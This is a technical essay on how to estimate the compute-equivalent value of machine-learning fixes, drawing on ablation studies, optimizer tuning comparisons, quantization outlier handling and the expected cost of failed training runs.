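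A score can't rise above 100 percent, so a straight line eventually fails. The usual alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. In 2025, Epoch AI used one to estimate how much compute the step from ordinary language models to the first reasoning models was worth. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fitted the curve to OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which it reached the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

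That figure describes the first reasoning models and shouldn't be applied to later ones. It also combines the effects of extra training and of the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch's researchers attribute about half of the gain in Anthropic's models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this longer thinking. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they warn that they had little data.

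Compute gains estimated from a sigmoid are also unreliable near its ends. Suppose the odds of a correct answer triple with every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 40 to 60 percent then corresponds to using about 5.5 times as much compute, while going from 90 to 99 percent corresponds to about 150 times as much. If the test has 200 questions and the improved model gets two more wrong, it scores 98 percent and the estimate drops from 150 to 35.

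The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They estimate a gain of more than 3,900-fold when human raters judge how well the model follows instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many others. The highest figure is for the quality the training was designed to improve. They also warn that researchers may pick benchmarks that make their own methods look good. A multiplier from a single benchmark therefore measures the gain on that task, and multiplying it by the compute of a whole training run would overstate the value of a narrow fix.

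### Scores that no amount of compute would reach

A very high CEG may also mean that compute is a poor way to improve the score. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, may be an example. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had taken an estimated 67 times as much compute, so the gain was above 67. A straight line fitted to PaLM's scores against compute put the gain at 1,700. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues found such figures implausible and suspected that the line did not describe how PaLM's scores change with compute.

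If the old model's score levels off below the new one's, C′ does not exist, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG function as undefined there. This is clearest when the improvement gives a model an ability it lacked. A language model with no access to the web can't look up today's news, however long it is trained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text, among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. Even if the old model's score keeps rising, C′ may be unattainable in practice. Epoch's researchers note that a very large CEG can imply a training run that needs more text than exists.

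Darcet and colleagues linked the fault that registers repair to larger models, so spending more compute on a bigger DINOv2 might have left its object discovery score unchanged or even lowered it. There would then be no compute multiplier to report for the main benefit. When more compute would not produce the same gain, it is better to report the change in score and to value the analysis by how much earlier the fix arrived.

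## How ablation experiments limit the estimate

A compute multiplier is easiest to measure when two training recipes differ in only one way. But a modern transformer differs from one built in 2017 in its normalization, positional encodings, activation functions and much else, and a fix derived from model analysis is one change among many. To isolate one change, researchers run ablation experiments, in which they remove one component of a model, or revert it to an older version, and measure how much worse the model gets. The result depends on the model's other components and on how carefully the researchers tuned the ablated model.

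### Adding a component or removing it

One can measure a component by adding it to an old recipe or by removing it from a modern one. Because components can affect one another, the two methods can give different multipliers, and either one may be larger. If components never interacted, the methods would give the same multiplier, and multiplying the multipliers for all the components would give the total gain from the old recipe to the new one.

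Suppose two changes each prevent training from becoming unstable. Adding either one to the old recipe helps a lot. The modern recipe has both, and removing one does little harm because the other still prevents instability. Each change therefore looks less valuable when researchers remove it than when they add it.

Suppose a new activation function helps only at a high learning rate (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters), and training with the old normalization fails at that rate. Then adding the activation function to the old recipe doesn't help, but removing it from the modern recipe makes that recipe much worse.

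The ideal way to value a fix is to add it to the recipe engineers were using when it was introduced. Published ablations often start from a different recipe, so it helps to know how much the choice of recipe can change the estimate.

### Ablations of a small modern transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and components that are standard today. They changed several of these components, one at a time, and trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried three learning rates per version, about a factor of 1.8 apart, and tried more if the best one was not their default. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

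An activation function is the nonlinear step inside the feed-forward part of a layer, and SwiGLU is a version where one learned signal scales another. Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, while the older sinusoidal encoding adds a pattern of waves to the input. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are two kinds of normalization, which can come before or after each attention or feed-forward step. An optimizer uses the measured error to update the parameters. SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step for each.

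| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each step | RMSNorm after each step | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm before each step | LayerNorm before each step | 1.09 |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Differences under 5% |

Models with a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of about 200, are very weak. They reach that loss with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, one ten-billionth of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The figure for rotary encoding also varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier tests that found savings of 10 to 30 percent, and another estimate of 70 percent. They expect the effect to depend on how much text the model processes at once, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments.

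Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings might shrink some of the gaps. For example, researchers long thought SGD unsuited to transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that brought it close to AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues used the study's recommended settings and still found a multiplier of 1.67. But they could hardly train with SGD at all on larger batches, so they may not have found its best settings.

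### When the parts multiply to more than the whole

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted the activation function, positional encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule together, and called the result the Retro Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains implies that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured figure was 1.33.

They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may work worse there than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit it, so the swap exaggerates how much better modern engines are. Likewise, an old component may hurt performance more in a modern transformer than it did with the components it was originally used with.

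However, the size of the discrepancy depends heavily on the method. The 1.33 comes from comparing scaling curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training curves give 2.7. The single-component figures seem to come from individual runs too, so 2.7 is probably the fairer comparison with 3.55.

There is another reason to doubt the lower figure. If there were just two components, each with a multiplier of 1.88 when removed, the product would be about 3.55. If the pair together gave only 1.33, a model with just one of them would have a multiplier of 1.33/1.88, or 0.71, relative to the old recipe, so adding either component alone would make the old model worse. If the pair gave 2.7, either component alone would give about 1.4, which fits better with experiments in which people added such components separately and saw gains. The real case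 has four components, though, and one of them could still be harmful without the others.

Gundlach and colleagues made the same comparison starting from an LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one token at a time and was common before transformers. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9, or 5.9 from individual training curves. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes, so this result adds little new evidence of interaction. For the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, which excludes those changes, the product of the separate gains is 6.1 (21.7 divided by 3.55) and the measured gain is 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33).

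The benefit of the four changes appears to depend little on scale, since the loss falls with exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the old one. Taken literally, this small gap would make the multiplier grow as compute to the power 0.045, roughly doubling it over seven orders of magnitude. But the curves were fitted to very small models, so the third decimal of an exponent is not reliable over such a long extrapolation.

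### Adding components to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead took a small GPT-2-style model, added one component at a time, and trained each version for 50,000 steps. If a version reached the baseline's final loss in half the steps, its multiplier was 2. They did this at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Added to the baseline | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
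|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| All three, by multiplication | 3.65 | 1.92 |

The measured totals are only 5 or 6 percent below the products, so these components barely interfere with one another. The combined multiplier fell by much more, from 3.5 to 1.8, when the model roughly doubled in size, although Sanderson and colleagues class all three components as improvements that help at every scale. Josephson, who took part in the work, gives the 3.5 figure in his article for a model of 165 million parameters. The paper reports it only for the smaller of its two models, so it should not serve as a general estimate.

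FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. It reorganizes the attention calculation to suit the memory of graphics chips without changing the result, so it saves time but should have a compute multiplier of exactly 1. Its measured multiplier of 1.06 suggests that random differences between runs can produce an apparent gain of 6 percent. A fix that cuts the reducible loss by 1 percent has a multiplier of 1.07 to 1.11, so an experiment like this could easily miss it.

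The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. The paper lists a best loss of 3.42 for sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, and 3.54 for the baseline, but gives sparse attention a multiplier of 0.96. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss can't have a multiplier below 1. Either the losses or the multipliers contain an error, which makes the 1.8 less reliable too.

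### Dividing the credit

When components interact, their multipliers don't give each one an obvious share of the total. Suppose fix *a* has a multiplier of 1.5 when added to the old recipe alone, fix *b* has 1.4, and the two together have 1.6. Multiplying the figures from adding each fix alone gives 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, which is too high. Removing *a* from the pair lowers the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.4, so *a* appears to be worth 1.6/1.4, or 1.14. Removing *b* gives 1.6/1.5, or 1.07. These two figures multiply to 1.22, which is too low.

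The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over every order in which the parts could have arrived. Because multipliers combine by multiplication, the averaging uses logarithms. Fix *a* has a multiplier of 1.5 if it comes first and 1.14 if it comes second, so its share is

ln m_a = ½ (ln 1.5 + ln 1.14)

which makes m_a about 1.31. The same calculation for *b*, with 1.4 and 1.07, gives 1.22. The shares now multiply to 1.6, as they should.

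The rule is hard to apply because it requires measuring every combination of components, which means 16 measurements for four components and 1,024 for ten. One-at-a-time ablations don't provide enough data. For their four changes, Gundlach and colleagues report the full set, the old set and the effect of each change on its own, which leaves out most of the 16 combinations.

More importantly, a fair share of the credit differs from a fix's actual effect, which depends on the order in which fixes came into use. If engineers were already using *b* when an analyst found *a*, her work raised their multiplier from 1.4 to 1.6, a factor of 1.14. If *b* arrived later, her fix was worth a factor of 1.5 until then and 1.14 afterwards. Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP a month and *b* comes into use two months after *a*. Counting extra effective compute, *a* contributes 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each of the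 first two months and about 0.14 × 10²⁴ in each of the next ten, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ over the year. Using the Shapley figure of 1.31 throughout would give 3.7 × 10²⁴. The Shapley value is useful for splitting a prize between two teams, but a funder who wants to know what would have happened without one team needs the multipliers in their historical order.

### Gains that disappear in someone else's model

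The multipliers so far come from people testing other people's components. More often, the figure for a fix comes from the researchers who proposed it, and those figures tend to be too high.

The best-known demonstration, now mostly of historical interest, is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). The researchers rebuilt many proposed changes in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter transformer on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation, keeping the training settings mostly the same. Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. Those that did were usually small, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the tests.

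To check for errors in their versions of 12 techniques, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. The techniques may also have done poorly because new methods need different settings. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, to try to bring its loss of 2.40 down to the ordinary transformer's 2.18. A later account of the experiment reports that 23 of the 25 still did worse.

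In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test of Transformer modifications with newer proposals. Their baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and already includes rotary encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU. They tested 19 changes (the paper counts the baseline as a twentieth method) and scored each model by its average on 12 benchmarks. To see how much the score varies by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They concluded that any gain below about half a percentage point could be luck.

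Six changes seemed to help and six seemed to hurt. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62 percent, so Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter test, which two of the improvements passed. One was HybridNorm, which mixes normalization before and after the steps of a layer. At 3 billion parameters, training with it broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero so that the weights no longer have to sum to one. It raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.2 percent, and it still helped in the larger model. A gate on the output of attention, combined with normalized queries and keys, had an effect too small to distinguish from noise.

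The larger models also give some reason for optimism, since all seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, and if that run was unlucky, all seven changes would look better than they are. The ranking of the seven also changed a lot between the two sizes, so a small test may show whether a change helps but not how much.

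They also found that benchmark scores can fall sharply when the loss barely changes, which affects any multiplier calculated from the loss. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, raised the loss by 2.4 percent but cut the average benchmark score by 16 points. For comparison, moving from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters raised the baseline's average by 1.6 points. Anyone valuing a fix to the attention step should therefore check benchmark scores as well as the loss.

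Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change. This prevents a favoured method from getting extra tuning, but it puts methods that need a different learning rate at a disadvantage. Some changes that failed here may work well for people who know how to use them.

### How much of a gain is tuning

Research on optimizers gives the clearest evidence on tuning, because several groups have measured the same methods with different amounts of care. Researchers have claimed that various new optimizers train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that choosing a better learning rate was enough to make AdamW itself up to twice as fast in a commonly used recipe for a small model. Much of the claimed gain came from comparing carefully tuned new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

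They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models, and a full search for AdamW at that size confirmed the prediction. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each table of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup over AdamW shrank from up to 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A fit to the results predicts that Muon will be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

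Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They argue that the learning rate and weight decay have to change with the model's width in a particular way for each optimizer. With their rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept these settings constant, the advantage quickly vanished. When they gave Muon a rule that works well for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW in the largest model.

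The two studies also differ in batch size and in how much data they used for each model, so tuning may not entirely explain the disagreement. Still, for similar models and the same optimizer, an engineer would save about 9 percent of the compute according to one study and about 29 percent according to the other. Such estimates are fragile because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2 percent change in the loss translates into about a 40 percent change in compute if the loss falls with an exponent of 0.05. An outsider valuing a fix that people have tested only once should assume at least this much uncertainty.

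Wen and colleagues recommend comparing models only at the end of training, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end and the ranking of two methods can flip as it does. Gundlach and colleagues' better versions passed the loss of 5.3 before their runs ended, while the worst version needed its whole run. The better versions had not had the full benefit of a falling learning rate by then, so their multipliers may be somewhat too low.

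The other detail, how Wen and colleagues calculate speed-ups, probably works in the opposite direction. They ask how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss at the same model size. That comparison is not compute-optimal for models that have already seen a lot of data, so the speed-ups on those models overstate the compute-equivalent gain.

### Comparing with the next-best alternative

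At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues also tested NAdamW, a modest variation on AdamW that anticipates the next step. It was also about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon and Soap no longer had a clear lead over it. Comparing Muon only with AdamW at that size would credit Muon with a saving of 9 percent, even though NAdamW could have provided nearly the same saving without it.

Dividing a fix's multiplier by that of its next-best alternative is enough when engineers would use only one of the two. To allow for combinations, take the recipe that engineers were using when the fix arrived, and let M_without be the highest multiplier they could have reached from there without the fix, using whatever else was available at the time. Let M_with be the highest they could have reached with the fix added to their options. The value of the fix is

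m = M_with / M_without

If nothing else was available, M_without is 1 and the fix is worth its full multiplier. If there was an alternative, the fix's value depends on whether the two work together. With the earlier invented figures, *a* is worth 1.6/1.4, or 1.14, to engineers who have *b*. If the two clashed and gave 1.3 together, engineers would use *a* alone, and it would be worth 1.5/1.4, or 1.07. If *a* had a multiplier of only 1.3 and clashed with *b*, they would ignore it, and it would be worth nothing to them, however good the analysis behind it was.

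Better tuning is also an alternative to the fix. Suppose a fix makes training 2 times as efficient as the default learning rate does, and a better learning rate alone would make it 1.9 times as efficient. If the fixed model gains nothing from tuning, the fix is worth a factor of 2/1.9, or about 1.05. If tuning raises the fixed model to 2.2, the fix is worth 2.2/1.9, or about 1.16. Researchers therefore have to tune the models with and without the fix with similar effort, which should be about as much as the engineers would really have spent. A company that never searches over learning rates could have gained more from the fix than a laboratory that tunes carefully.

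The list of alternatives should include only those that engineers could have known about at the time. A remedy published a year later reduces the value of the fix from that date on, but not its value in the first year. The remedy should not count against the fix at all if its inventors got the idea from the same analysis, because without that analysis the remedy would have been missing too.

In practice, M_without is the hardest number to find. Researchers who propose a fix have little reason to use their compute to improve competing methods, and the baseline has usually changed by the time somebody runs a fair comparison. Published figures give a rough range for Muon. Wen and colleagues' results put its value over NAdamW at about 1.0 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. If we instead use Qiu and colleagues' figure of 1.4 over AdamW, and assume that NAdamW would still have given 1.1, the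 value is 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27.

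## Fixes that save memory, inference or failed runs

Some valuable fixes barely change the training loss, so a comparison of losses gives them a multiplier of about 1. Such a fix may let a finished model run on half as many chips, or keep an expensive training run from collapsing. Estimating the compute saved requires other information, such as how much hardware a company uses to serve its model, or how likely the run was to fail.

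### Outliers and 8-bit numbers

Language models commonly store each number in 16 bits. Quantization rounds these numbers to a coarser format, such as 8-bit integers, which take half the memory and can be multiplied faster by graphics chips (GPUs). The simplest method divides every number in a table by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. For 8 bits, the step is the largest absolute value divided by 127. If the largest value is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and a value of 0.3 becomes 30. If the largest value is 127, the step is 1 and 0.3 becomes zero, so one extreme value can make most of the others round to zero.

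Large language models produce such values, mostly in their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) examined models of up to 13 billion parameters. The paper defined an outlier dimension as a position in the model's vectors where values reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 percent of tokens. The share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 percent between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, about the size at which the usual 8-bit methods began to fail. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1 percent.

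Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the few outlier dimensions in 16 bits and multiplied the other 99.9 percent of values in 8 bits. Their 13-billion-parameter model then had a perplexity of 12.45, the same as before quantization, whereas the simplest 8-bit method gave 19.08. The fix cut the memory use of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96.

Handling two formats takes time, however. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, found that LLM.int8() usually ran slower than the 16-bit original. With a 13-billion-parameter model and inputs of 256 tokens, it took 237 milliseconds per batch instead of 153. Their own method took 112. It relies on a further observation, that outliers stay in the same dimensions from token to token, while the weights (the parameters that multiply the activations) are fairly even and easy to round. Xiao and colleagues therefore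 divide each activation dimension j by a factor s_j and multiply the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

s_j = max|X_j|^a / max|W_j|^(1−a)

Here X_j and W_j are the activations and weights of that dimension, and a is usually 0.5. If the largest activation is 64 and the largest weight is 1, s_j is 8, and both maxima become 8. All the large multiplications can then use 8-bit integers. On seven benchmarks, the 175-billion-parameter model OPT-175B averaged 66.9 percent before this treatment and 66.8 percent after.

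The outlier analysis added much more for OPT-175B than for BLOOM. ZeroQuant, which other researchers developed in parallel with LLM.int8(), rounds in smaller groups and does not treat outliers differently. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, ZeroQuant cut OPT-175B's average from 71.6 to 31.7 percent, close to guessing, while LLM.int8() scored 71.4. On BLOOM, ZeroQuant scored 67.4 percent, against 68.0 for LLM.int8() and 68.2 for the original model, so someone running only BLOOM could have had nearly the whole benefit without knowing about outliers.

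Someone who only needed to save memory could also have stored the weights in 8 bits and done the arithmetic in 16 bits, as the developers of the model GLM-130B did. It is unclear whether this was an independent alternative, because Dettmers and colleagues report that GLM-130B used insights from their work.

### From faster inference to hardware

Both methods apply to a finished model, so their compute-equivalent gain in training is exactly 1. In inference (running the model for users), they make each operation faster but don't reduce the number of operations, so the natural unit for the savings is GPU-hours. If a fix makes a model s times as fast on the same chips, with the same accuracy, it saves 1 − 1/s of the GPU-hours.

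Xiao and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.56 times when a model reads its input, and of 1.19 to 1.36 times when OPT-175B generates text. These speedups cut running time by 16 to 36 percent, depending on the workload. A model with 530 billion parameters needed 8 GPUs instead of 16. The time per batch hardly changed, so GPU time fell by 45 percent for inputs of 128 tokens and 52 percent for inputs of 256.

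If a fix speeds up inference, a company could use the freed chips for training. Suppose it spends 1 million GPU-hours a month on inference and 2 million on training, and the fix makes inference 1.25 times as fast. That frees 200,000 GPU-hours, enough for 10 percent more training, or a multiplier of 1.1 on the training budget. For a laboratory that serves few users, the multiplier might be 1.01. This conversion assumes that the chips suit both jobs and that demand stays the same. If cheaper answers attract more users, the company may keep all its chips on inference and serve more answers instead of training more.

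Memory savings are harder to convert into compute or time because their value depends on whether they let a model fit. The weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take 350 gigabytes in 16 bits and 175 in 8. A university server with eight 24-gigabyte cards has 192 gigabytes, so it can run the model in 8 bits but not in 16. A server with eight 80-gigabyte cards can run it either way, and quantization frees some of the cards. One could value the university's saving at the price of a bigger server, but only if it would otherwise have bought one. If not, it is more honest to report the largest model the server can run, which Dettmers and colleagues give as 175 billion parameters with quantization and 66 billion without.

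### How engineers handle outliers now

*OCGQuant* (2026) still reports outliers across layers and model families, with the most extreme values in the Qwen3 models. 8-bit inference is no longer the main difficulty, and recent work mostly aims to use 4 bits for weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. A single outlier does more damage at 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

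One common remedy is to rotate the vectors, which spreads a large value over many dimensions. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), and a matching rotation of the weights keeps the output the same. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) combined rotation with SmoothQuant's scaling and closed about 10 to 30 percent of the remaining gap between 4-bit and 16-bit models. *PLoQ* (2026) compares rotation with methods that keep an eighth of the directions at 8 bits, an approach that builds on LLM.int8(), and adapts part of its own method to each prompt. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) addresses the cause of the outliers by changing the softmax so that attention heads can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, which stops the outliers from growing.

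People disagree about how much quantization can still improve. *OffQ* (2026) describes reliable 4-bit quantization as still challenging, while *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) calls existing methods near-lossless. Either way, the next-best alternative to a new fix for outliers is now rotation, not plain rounding.

Outliers also matter in 4-bit training, where correcting for them does lower the loss. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers throughout training and found that early spikes drift between dimensions but later settle in a few fixed ones, so a training program can look for them occasionally instead of at every step. Their recipe corrects the rounding error in those dimensions and keeps some sensitive operations in higher precision. In a model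 with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the loss gap with 16-bit training from 0.94 percent to 0.58 percent.

To convert this to a compute multiplier, we can assume a 16-bit loss of 2.5 and use the irreducible loss of 1.69 and exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. To reach the same loss as 16-bit training, 4-bit training would then need about 1.20 times as many operations without the fix and 1.12 times as many with it. The multiplier is 1.20/1.12, or about 1.07, though this is rough because the scaling law comes from a different kind of model. Under the same assumptions, 4-bit training saves time only if each operation runs more than about 1.20 times as fast as in 16 bits without the fix, or 1.12 times as fast with it.

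### Attention logits that keep growing

Some faults waste more compute because they can ruin a training run. For example, attention logits, the scores that go into the softmax in an attention step, can grow so large that almost all of the weight goes to one token. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the first token more than 0.9999 of the weight. The loss may then jump, or it may diverge, meaning it rises and doesn't recover.

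Each logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the length of both quadruples it. *QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in these lengths can reinforce itself. When a token's information helps reduce the loss, training lengthens its key, which can in turn lengthen the queries that use it.

Dehghani and colleagues ran into the problem in 2023 while training an image model with 22 billion parameters. They addressed it with query-key normalization, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) also credits the method to Henry and colleagues (2020). As with registers, the diagnosis gave people a reason to use an existing method.

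Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that the fault can be studied with little compute, because small models also develop it when the learning rate is high enough, and normalization fixes it in them too. Without normalization, the learning rate at which training fails falls as models grow. The researchers predicted from the growth of logits in small models that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by experiment. Comparing models with and without normalization at a low learning rate, where both train normally, would miss most of its benefit.

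Normalization doesn't suit every model. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a language model that uses 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token. The team used the Muon optimizer, and logits exploded more often than with AdamW. In a trial run with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits soon passed 1,000. The team could not normalize K2's attention keys because, to save memory, the model never computes them in full during inference.

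After each training step, their solution, QK-Clip, finds the largest logit S of every attention head. If S is above a threshold τ, which was 100 for K2, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring the logit back to τ. In the basic case, it multiplies both by √(τ/S). If S is 400, this halves both, and the logit falls to 100. (K2's position-dependent weights need slightly different treatment.) During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of heads exceeded the threshold at least once, and none did after that. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss.

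In an ablation on a model with 3 billion parameters, QK-Clip made almost no difference to the loss, so the method used for ordinary architecture changes would give it a multiplier of about 1. That is a good result for this fix, because it means QK-Clip protects training with almost no harm to the model's performance. Other developers have since adopted it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes support for it in NVIDIA's training software, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with it.

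### The price of a failed run

Suppose a run has a probability p of failing once, and a failure wastes a share d of the run's compute, which the engineers must then repeat. A fix that removes the risk has an expected multiplier of

m = 1 + p · d

If a run has a 30 percent chance of a failure that would waste 10 percent of its compute, a fix that prevents the failure has an m of 1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.03. Training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at six FLOP per active parameter per token. On a run of that size, the fix saves 9 × 10²² FLOP on average. It saves 3 × 10²³ FLOP in the 30 percent of runs that would have failed and nothing in the others.

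The formula holds only if the fix uses no extra compute and always works. If the fix only cuts the risk from 30 to 10 percent and adds 1 percent to training compute, the multiplier is 1.03/(1.01 × 1.01), or about 1.01.

The probability, p, is the weakest part of this estimate. Kimi Team write that logits above 1,000 usually lead to instability, including large spikes and occasional divergence, but they give no frequencies and did not train K2 without clipping. *MERIT* (2025) cites Wortsman and colleagues for a much higher danger level, around 10,000. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in a finished Qwen2.5 model, and they hardly changed in further training. So large logits don't always mean a run is about to fail. If p is between 5 and 60 percent and d is between 2 and 20 percent, the multiplier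 is between 1.001 and 1.12.

### When the run could not finish

The figure rises steeply if the engineers lose more of the run or face the same risk at every restart. In the second case, the expected number of failures is p/(1 − p).

| Risk without the fix | Expected multiplier |
|---|---|
| 30% chance of losing 10% of the run, at most once | 1.03 |
| The same, with the risk returning after each restart | 1.04 |
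| 30% chance of losing the whole run, at most once | 1.30 |
| The same, with the risk returning after each restart | 1.43 |
| 90% chance of losing the whole run at every attempt | 10 |
| Certain failure at every attempt | No finite value |

The last rows describe engineers who keep repeating a plan that doesn't work. Real engineers would change something, so the multiplier depends on their next-best alternative. For K2, one alternative was AdamW. In comparisons by Wen and Qiu and their colleagues, Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW was roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times in models of about a billion parameters. If Muon was unusable at K2's scale without clipping, and if the same advantage held there, QK-Clip was worth a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4 because it let the team keep Muon. People attribute this same gain to Muon, so crediting it to both would count it twice.

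A team that discovers the problem late uses more compute. Suppose a run collapses irrecoverably after using 60 percent of its compute, and the engineers start again with an optimizer that needs 1.2 times as much. In total they use 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 times the original budget. If the chance of this was 30 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.24. For the next run they would choose the safer optimizer from the start, so the fix would be worth a multiplier of no more than 1.2.

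Engineers can also lower the learning rate, and other remedies keep appearing. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) proposes separate learning rates for different parameters, but it came out four months after the K2 report, too late to count as an alternative for K2. The remedies also differ in how fast the model learns. In tests on long sequences, *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) found that a model with query-key normalization trained stably but learned much more slowly than one in which some heads attend only to nearby tokens.

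QK-Clip and query-key normalization do not remove every risk. In *Musec* (2026), Muon diverged at a very high learning rate both with and without QK-Clip. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for tabular data, learned scaling factors kept growing even after the developers added query-key normalization, although the loss stayed nearly constant.

### Faults that need no new method

Sometimes the analysis only has to locate a fault, because the repair is obvious. *Motif 3* reports such a fault in QK-Clip. In early experiments, several heads shared a key projection, and clipping shrank its weights faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. If the team had first seen this in the main run, the failed-run formula would apply, with d as the share of the run they had to repeat.

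Zhang and colleagues separate "localizing", which finds the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, from "steering", which changes it. When the fault is in the training data, almost all of the saving comes from localizing, because the repair is to delete the bad examples and train again.

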